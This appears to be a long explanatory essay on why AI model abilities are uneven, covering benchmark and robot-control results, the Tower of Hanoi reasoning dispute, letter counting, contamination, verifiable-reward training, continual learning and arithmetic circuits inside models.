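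A second round in November included newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the other failings harder to correct, because a model that can't recognise better work is unlikely to revise its own.

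The test is hard enough that many well-educated adults would presumably fail some of the tasks too, so the results don't show that models lack abilities that nearly everyone has. The averages also leave out at least one success, a basic chart-making task that Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Images, screens and robots

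Models have improved a lot at tasks that involve seeing and acting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also build detailed three-dimensional models, such as a car's transmission. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. The painting was remarkably good after five iterations.

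The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran a broader test in November, described in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with a different room, lighting and layout.

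GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The results varied much more between tasks than between these models.

| Task | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Reaching the goal without moving a package | Every model, in every attempt |
| Toy piano | Playing the given melody | Most models in most attempts; GPT-6.2 Astra in all ten |
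| Abacus | Showing the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra in all ten |
| Conveyor | Fitting a part fully onto a cart | GPT-6.2 Astra in all ten |
| Dishwasher | Leaving a dish in the rack | Five dishes in 90 attempts by all models |
| Laundry | Putting every piece in the washing machine | No model got a single piece in |

Nearly any adult could load a washing machine by hand. The firm gives no results for people controlling the same robot, who might also find its three-fingered hands awkward. Comparing the robot with everyday human ability is therefore a fair way to describe what the whole system can do, but it doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the language model.

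Comparing language models with software built for robots avoids part of this difficulty. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports the results of RoboColiseum, a simulated contest that made this comparison in October. Four general models, led by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, used the same control software. They scored far above the specialised robot models on following instructions and understanding space. But all four scored below one specialised model, Paimon, on general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. Better manipulation was evidently possible in the simulation, so the simulation's limits can't fully explain the language models' poor results.

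The contest's organisers also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same failed movement. Every model also did worse when the organisers added noise to the images or covered part of the lens.

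### Which features of a task predict success

Much of this profile fits the rule that models do best when a program can check the answer. They do well at proofs and code but worse at judgments no program can check, such as which research finding matters most. But part of the contrast comes from what people count as success. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried, and the result was historic. Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch's requirements and still didn't reach the standard for staff. Failed attempts at a proof waste little more than computing time when a program can discard them, but someone at Epoch has to read each piece of work to find its faults. The gap between mathematics and office work therefore reflects how reliable a model has to be as well as how able it is.

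The rule also has a clear exception in the laundry task, where every model failed completely even though a program can easily detect whether clothes are in a washing machine.

Dividing tasks into text and perception explains the laundry results better but doesn't fit some other results. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart in all ten attempts, which takes both vision and precise movement. Clothes may be harder than machine parts because they are soft and change shape, but dishes are rigid and the models almost never got them into the rack. Some of the models' failures at Epoch, such as misreading their own experiments, had little to do with vision or movement.

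In software, models succeed less often as tasks get longer, at least outside the range from two to 30 minutes. But task length is a poor guide to success across different kinds of work. Models have solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, yet they fail at chores that take a person a minute or two.

Familiarity is the hardest feature to apply, because whether a task is "new" depends partly on whether one means the answer, the method or the question. The solution to an open problem can't have been in the training data, but the methods behind it may well have been. The paper that narrowed the strip for the Riemann hypothesis proved a new result of a standard type, and it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Epoch's research tasks, reusing existing ideas counted as a weakness. Combining known methods can be enough to prove a theorem that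 someone else has stated, but proposing a new research project requires something more.

These features also tend to occur together. Epoch's harder tasks are difficult to check, loosely specified and dependent on what Epoch happens to want, so we can't tell from the results which of these causes the trouble. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. In a RoboColiseum task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it properly. When the testers added an instruction to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The added instruction didn't change how easy the task was to check, how much it depended on vision or how long it was.

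## Checking whether a failure or a success is real

A model that lifts a pot only after someone tells it to grip the handles may have had the skill all along, or the instruction may have supplied the missing part. Psychologists face the same problem with infants and animals. They distinguish competence, what a creature can do, from performance, what it does under particular test conditions. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction too.

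Babies, for example, drop their favourite toys, perhaps because they don't know that things fall, or perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists devised a test that needs no hand control. They showed infants some objects that rested on a surface and others that seemed to float, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Similarly, chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle.

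In both cases, the researchers removed the suspected obstacle and tested again. This step is essential with language models because people can easily think of an excuse for almost any failure. The excuse is convincing only if the model does better once the obstacle is gone.

Firestone recommends giving machines human constraints, giving people machine constraints, and adapting the task to suit each. His cases come mostly from image recognition, where even the input can differ, though less than it does with text. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, while a machine may get a picture that is equally sharp throughout.

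### Letter counting and the format of the input

For a while, the best-known silly failure of language models was miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a model never receives the letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, strings of characters that often occur together. According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, so the model receives three numbers.

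The number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's. To count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, the model must have learned from other text that "st" has none, "raw" has one and "berry" has two, and it must then add them up. A person can look at the ten letters, but people also make mistakes. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the first token as "str", which would put a fourth r in the word. In that paper's test, GPT-4o often failed when asked to count the r's in 7,790 words.

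Tokens are only part of the explanation, however. *CharBench* (2025) found that models' accuracy at counting letters depends strongly on how many times the letter occurs and less on how the tokeniser divides the word, so counting itself seems to be difficult for the models.

A tester can try to tell the two causes apart by putting a separator between the letters, so that each letter gets its own token, and asking again. If the score rises, the format was part of the problem. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) used this method on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to the paper, a tokeniser often merges a letter with the separator next to it, so the tester also has to check that each letter has its own token.

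Letter counting can produce misleading successes as well. The best models eventually got "strawberry" right, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still got slight variations wrong in November 2025. Gemini answered incorrectly when the word was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself. These examples were selected from a few attempts to make the models fail, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models failed. They still show that a correct answer to a famous question is weak evidence that a model can count letters.

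### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a much larger argument about whether a failure was real. The team, at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that it could make harder step by step without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each with up to 64,000 tokens for its working and answer. The team analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

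| Puzzle | Task | Where most models' accuracy had fallen to about zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping forwards | About 4 checkers a side (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
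| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given order | By 30 blocks |

Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The most embarrassing objection, made by Lawsen (2025) in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen's paper, partly written by Claude, was a joke, but the objection is correct. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles from a revised version. They replied that their finding of a collapse still held, because most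 models already failed with three pairs, typically around the fourth move.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. The early collapse was therefore a weakness of particular models, not of language models in general.

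Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but a simple method works for that version. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this never separates an actor from the right agent. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so a puzzle's size can be a poor guide to its difficulty.

Lawsen also objected that the models had too little room to write out their answers. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens. The limit is enough for 12 disks, which need about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13, which need about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, the collapse came at about eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that this was far below the limit and suggested that the models were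 stopping early by choice.

Chan (2025) reran the test in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* and found some support for this suggestion. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through them. This could explain why the models wrote less on the larger puzzles. It doesn't explain the failures at eight disks. The first wrong move there typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, whereas a model that only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

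Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output limit more directly by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from where the last one ended, so no single answer had to be long. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, and they often made only legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions. A harness, the software around a model in a test, can therefore hide an ability as well as help to show it.

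The instructions can also ask for more than the test requires. In Blocks World, the prompt asked for a solution with the fewest moves, which can be very hard to find, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Lawsen argued that a model that followed the instructions could waste effort on a harder problem than it needed to solve.

### How small errors produce a collapse

A model's accuracy can drop suddenly even if it still understands the puzzle. Suppose each move in the Tower of Hanoi has the same probability p of being right, regardless of earlier moves. The chance of a perfect solution with n disks is then p^(2^n − 1).

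| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | Perfect solutions if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If the model made one error in every hundred moves, it would seem competent at five disks and hopeless at eight, even though it used the same method for both.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues overlook this when they interpret their results in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain difficulty. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But elsewhere in the paper they use the same formula and note that it leads to a sharp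 collapse, so a system that follows the right method and makes occasional errors would produce the same curve.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before the 50th with 12, even though the early moves should be equally easy.

The number of attempts also matters. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks with the usual randomness in its word choice. At that rate, it would have an 87% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts are useful if a simulator can pick out the correct answer, but not if the first answer has to be right. Small samples also make it hard to prove that a model can't do something. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%.

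When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. The researchers had expected an improvement, since following a method should be easier than finding one. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models probably knew the method already. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they were nearly always right, although he ran few trials. In Checker Jumping, the supplied method was to try possible moves and back up from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution. *LEAD* (2026) has a better design, because it supplies the best strategy for both puzzles and asks for the position after every move. A tester can then tell whether a model chose a wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

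We also don't know how many people would pass. Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 moves without an error and would write a program instead. *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model* quotes a critic who says that people don't solve ten disks by hand either. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the general mistake of scoring non-human performance against an inflated idea of what people can do. A patient person might well finish a real eight-disk puzzle, but they could see where the disks were. A fairer comparison would have people write out all 255 moves without looking at a puzzle.

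The original finding now supports only a narrower claim, that several reasoning models from 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred steps of a method they knew. This weakness would matter in any long task where nothing catches the errors, but it is very different from a barrier to reasoning in general. A model can also get around it when a program checks each step.

### Contamination, shortcuts and rewording

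A success can be as misleading as a failure. For example, a model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible case in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. People did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were no harder, but models did worse. The 2024 questions may have been in the models' training data. The evidence is only suggestive, because each year has 30 questions and a few of them could suit people better than models.

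The simplest way to avoid testing memorised answers is to use questions written after the model's training ended. Generating new puzzles automatically also prevents a model from memorising the exact answers, but it may still have learned the method for solving them. For example, programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet, so a model may have learned the method well even if its training data didn't include a particular puzzle.

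A model can also succeed by using a shortcut, a feature of the test that happens to go with the right answer. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Mitchell describes an AI system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, which photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include. Another system did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, because certain keywords tended to appear with certain answers. Testing on new photographs from the same collection would not expose the first shortcut, because the rulers would follow the same pattern. The tester has to remove the rulers or add them to photographs of harmless growths.

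Rewording a question helps check whether a failure or a success is real, because it changes the wording but not the method needed to solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of elementary-school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. A model that understands such a problem should do about as well when the numbers change, but the models of the time did worse. They did worse still when the team added a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as that some of the fruit in a counting problem was smaller than average.

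The result is now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced those in the study. Chan considers this sensitivity to wording one of the better criticisms of language models, but had already observed in 2025 that the models were getting harder to trick. People are also sensitive to how a question is framed, so a small drop in performance after rewording is not unique to machines. Rewording is still a good check because anyone can try it on a new model in an afternoon.

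### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Even an answer that is correct, new and free of shortcuts may reveal less about a model than it would about a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. It represents an understanding of a concept as a function that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. One such function is correct, and people misunderstand the concept in only a limited number of ways. For instance, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

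A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every mistaken version of f that a person might plausibly have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a keystone. If a model answers the keystone correctly but its f still differs from f*, it has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages. Exams written for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand in the same ways as people.

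The team used definitions as keystones. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples of the same concepts were valid, produce their own examples, and edit examples to make them valid or invalid. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly.

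| Task | Average potemkin rate | Lowest rate for one model | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then correctly identified its words as not rhyming.

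The first row looks worse than it is. Guessing is wrong half the time, so the team doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. A score of 0.55 means the models misjudged about 27% of the examples, which is bad but much better than guessing. The other two rows are ordinary error rates.

Some of the failures may also come from the format of the input. Rhymes and syllables depend on sound and spelling, which tokens partly hide, so a model could understand a haiku and still miscount its syllables. Input format can't explain the failures in game theory. In the psychology tasks, the "correct" answers were experts' judgements of posts in an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable people could disagree about some of those judgements.

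The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a person who passes a keystone can use the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues treat as true by definition. But a definition is a keystone only if people who can give it can also apply it, and plenty of students can probably recite the definition of Pareto optimality without recognising an example. To show that the gap is peculiar to models, researchers would have to test people on the same definitions and tasks. Whatever the result, anyone who wants to know whether a model can use a concept should test that directly, because a good definition isn't enough.

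### When help starts to supply the ability

Each of these checks changes one thing about a test and looks for a change in the result.

| Check | What to change | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Separate the letters or present the material another way | The format hid part of the problem |
| Instructions | Ask for exactly what the grader will check | The model was attempting a different task |
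| Output limit | Allow more room or ask for the answer in parts | The model lacked room to answer |
| Harness | Change the tools, memory or division of work | The surrounding software helped or got in the way |
| Attempts | Run the same test many times | The model is unreliable, not incapable |
| Human comparison | Give people the same test under the same conditions | The test demanded more than people can do |
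| Contamination | Use questions written after training | The model had seen the old questions |
| Shortcuts | Remove or reverse a suspicious clue | The clue was doing the work |
| Rewording | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details | The model relied on familiar wording |
| Use | Ask the model to apply what it has explained | The explanation was a poor guide to ability |

Helping a model with a task it failed reveals an ability if the help removes an obstacle but leaves the model to make the decisions the test is meant to measure. In the Tower of Hanoi, allowing a longer answer does this because it gives no clue about which disk to move. A simulator that rejects illegal moves supplies part of the ability, because avoiding them is part of the task. If the model is given the strategy, the test still measures whether it can follow the strategy, but not whether it could have discovered it.

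Researchers disagree about whether a success counts when the model wrote a program to achieve it. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, regards success with code as a victory for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and thinks it is little evidence of how well the models reason unaided. Shojaee and colleagues similarly compare the model to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. Chan replies that chatbots already come with tools for running code, and that there is no good reason to judge only the language model when the whole system can do the task.

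Chan is right if the question is how far a system is from general intelligence, because a person who solves a tedious puzzle by writing a program has still solved it. But as Marcus points out, the program may be a copy of a widely published one. A tester could check for copying by changing the puzzle's rules so that no published program solves it.

It also helps to ask whether the same assistance would be available for a task nobody had seen before. A tool for running code would still be available, but the advice to grip a pot by its handles would not, because someone had to watch the model fail and work out what was wrong before they could give it. The same is true of the correction that fixed GPT-6 Astra's failures on a memory task.

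A final check is to give the same tool to a much weaker model. If the weak model then does as well as the strong one, the tool is probably supplying most of the ability, but if the strong model still does much better, the difference must come from the model. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that tools greatly reduced the collapse on long problems even for small models, partly by moving the calculation outside the model.

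## Finding what causes the unevenness

If a failure survives these checks, its cause affects how soon it is likely to disappear. More examples should help if a model fails because its training text contained few examples of a task, but they will help much less if it fails because it can't learn from experience. Researchers have proposed several causes, including the rarity of a task in the training text, the lack of a program that can check the answers, the models' inability to keep learning after release, and a tendency to build one skill out of many narrow rules. A single failure can easily have more than one of these causes.

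### Rare tasks and improbable answers

A language model trained to predict the next word of internet text gets far more practice at some tasks than at others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would therefore do worse when a task is rare or when its correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if probability should be irrelevant to the task.

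Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but people use some shifts much more than others. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on online forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and writers explaining the cipher often choose a shift of 1. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. With every other shift it decoded less than 3%. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with a shift of 2, but GPT-4 decoded only 2% of those sentences.

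The same pattern appeared in other tasks:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Other version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Calculating | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending | 82% | Descending (also common) | 80% |

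The last row is a useful control. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 had trouble with reversal only where the reversed version was rare, so reversal itself was probably not the problem.

The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of those whose words were unlikely and out of order. Its mistakes often made the text more probable. When a sentence ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 changed the last word to "own". With a shift of 10, it once produced the start of Hamlet's soliloquy instead of the message.

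McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits a coded message, so the first factor on the right should be enough to determine it. But for a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the second factor can decide between them. If "owl" fits the code ten times as well as "own" by the model's estimate, but "own" is a hundred times as likely at the end of that sentence, the model would favour "own" by ten to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

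GPT-4 is now obsolete, and the researchers mostly asked it for an answer without any working. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored 99.9% on the second-letter acronyms and scored similarly on the common and rare versions of all five tasks. The gap came back when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. For ciphers and acronyms, it also wrote much more working on the rare version, even where its accuracy was the same.

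If rarity is the main cause of a failure, models should stop failing on easy versions of the task as they get better at working step by step, but still struggle with harder versions. A test can't detect this pattern if the model scores nearly 100% on everything. The results for o1 are two years old, so we can't use them to judge how large the effect is in current models.

Rarity in the training data can't explain all of the unevenness, however, because models have their clearest lead over people on open mathematical problems, whose proofs nobody has written yet.

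### Practice that a program can score

Verifiable rewards are a more promising explanation for that lead. In training on coding, for example, a model makes many attempts at writing a function. A program tests each attempt and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and training reinforces the steps in the successful ones. This doesn't require example solutions, so the model isn't limited to methods that people have already written down.

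Some of the attempts have to succeed, though. If the model has a 1% chance of passing, 500 attempts will include about five successes to learn from. If its chance is one in a million, all 500 will almost certainly fail, and the model can't learn anything from a pass-or-fail score. This kind of practice therefore works best on skills the model already has in a weak form.

Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that progress is jagged because some tasks are easier to verify than others. Conventional software automates tasks whose procedure a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate tasks whose results someone can verify. To practise a task, a model needs an environment that can be reset after each attempt, allows many attempts, and rewards them automatically. Otherwise, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned on other tasks will generalise. Mathematics and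 programming meet all three conditions, but creative and strategic work generally doesn't.

The simulated laundry task that every model failed also seems to meet them, but models won't get better at such a task if nobody sets up the practice. *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, notes on a talk Karpathy gave in 2026, adds that models' abilities also depend on what AI companies choose to work on and where they expect to make money, which would help explain such cases. The notes give the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, reportedly because OpenAI had added chess games to the training data.

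This addition makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Almost any failure on a checkable task could be due to a lack of attention from developers, and outsiders usually can't find out what a company trained its models on.

Long tasks are also hard to train on. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) pointed out that a model attempting a two-hour computer task has to do two hours of work before it gets any score. This was a reason to expect slow progress in using computers, and models still have to do a lot of work for each score they learn from. But progress on long software tasks has been rapid, with METR's time horizon recently doubling about twice as fast as before 2025.

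The most important uncertainty is how much such training improves abilities that no program can check. Some evidence suggests that training on some checkable tasks improves performance on others. OpenAI trained o1 on reasoning problems, and few of them probably involved joining the second letters of words, but o1 did that almost perfectly. But GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Programs can check much of the work in both subjects, so being the best at one checkable subject doesn't make a model the best at another.

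Evidence about uncheckable work is harder to interpret. The models' lack of original ideas in Epoch AI's research tasks may mean that their practice in mathematics and code didn't transfer. Or the practice may have transferred quite well, and the models would have been much worse without it. Comparing a company's old and new models doesn't settle this, because companies change many things between releases. A better experiment would be to take two copies of one model, give only one extra practice in mathematics and code, and have people grade both on editing or research design without knowing which was which.

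Developers can also use a language model to score work that an ordinary program can't check, but the training is then only as good as the scoring. The models in Epoch's test preferred their own output to better work by people, so a scoring model with the same preference would reward some of the faults that the developers were trying to remove.

If Karpathy is right, gaps should close fastest where someone can write a reliable checker and has a reason to pay for the practice. How many gaps remain depends on how well models transfer what they learn in practice to other tasks. If they transfer it well, a moderate number of practice environments could be enough for most office work. Otherwise, developers would need new environments for almost every job, unless the models could learn the job by doing it.

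### Learning on the job

People do learn that way, and Patel argued in June 2025 that this is the main reason they are useful. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce a podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays. These are short, text-only tasks, and Patel rated the models five out of ten at them. A human editor who began at that level would notice small mistakes, work out what the audience liked and be much better after six months. The models didn't improve, because nothing they did changed their parameters.

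Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next. However good the advice became, no student could play just from reading it. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, companies would still automate many individual tasks, but less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel accepted that a model can improve within a session by keeping its experience in a long context window or in notes. After seeing Patel rewrite a bad paragraph, a model would often make good suggestions for the next one. But the improvement vanished when the session ended, and summaries preserved it badly. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would sometimes undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work because the summary of the earlier session left out the reason for it.

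The saxophone is a rather favourable example for Patel's argument, because playing it is a physical skill that nobody can fully put into words. Much of what an office worker learns, such as which client hates phone calls, is easy to write down. But a model can have the right material available and still fail to learn from it. Fable 5.1, for example, produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's chart style available.

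Robot tests from 2026 provide some evidence about notes, although their designers weren't testing Patel's argument. GPT-6 Astra did better in RoboColiseum when it had a record of its earlier actions, which suggests that a written record is enough memory for a short task. The models in Artificial Analysis's test also relied on notes and code from their practice attempts, and their results ranged from perfect to very poor. To find out how much the practice contributed, someone would have to run the same models without it.

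The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a different reply in a comment on Patel's essay. Greenblatt guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. On this view, models lack nothing fundamental. They judge their own work less reliably than people do and need more examples to learn the same thing, but both weaknesses were already shrinking. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary further training on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would fix Patel's particular podcasting problems.

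Greenblatt added that most useful tasks had some other bottleneck. In software, models in mid-2025 couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at acting independently. This objection was good at the time but is weaker for models that can finish a week's work, because a person learns little about a job in three hours and a great deal in a month. If the lack of continual learning is an important limitation, it should become more noticeable as tasks get longer and depend more on knowledge of one workplace.

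Predictions vary widely about when models will be able to learn on the job. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. One *AI 2027* forecaster replied with even odds by the end of 2028, because AI would speed up the research. He imagined developers retraining models on workplace data every week and eventually every day. That December, Patel expected companies to release early versions of this ability in 2026 but thought matching people could take another five to ten years.

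*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* connects this with the practice environments that developers were buying to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. The first claim is too strong, because an employer may still prefer a worker who already knows how to use a spreadsheet, and a developer has to teach the model only once to benefit every copy. The second is more persuasive, at least if AGI has to include the full range of human abilities, since learning a new job is one of them.

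A lack of continual learning can't explain every gap, though. Karpathy gives the example of a model that can reorganise 100,000 lines of code but may also advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Knowing that the car has to be there doesn't take six months of experience in a job.

### One method or many narrow rules

The car wash answer looks like the result of a rule such as "if it's 50 metres away, walk", which is right for most errands. We can't tell from the answer alone whether the model used such a rule, but researchers can sometimes find out by examining the network.

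In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that four openly available models, with up to 70 billion parameters, use for simple arithmetic. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the right answer less likely, the component mattered. In their main model, Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it could solve.

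Within those components, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were mostly responsible for the answer. Each neuron tended to respond to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Many of them slightly raised the probability of answers that fitted their pattern, and the correct answer usually got the largest total increase. For example, if one neuron raises the probability of results from 150 to 180 and another does the same for results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get both increases, and further neurons could single out 158.

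The researchers checked this by switching off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. When the model got a sum wrong, its rules gave slightly less support to the right answer, though it wasn't short of relevant rules.

These models are old and had to answer in one step. They also took in numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, which makes the column-by-column method taught in schools hard to use. Still, Anthropic found something similar in one of its Claude models in 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ht0324's review of that research, describes a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. For 36 + 59, another part of the model estimated the total at around 92. The only number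 ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, the correct answer.
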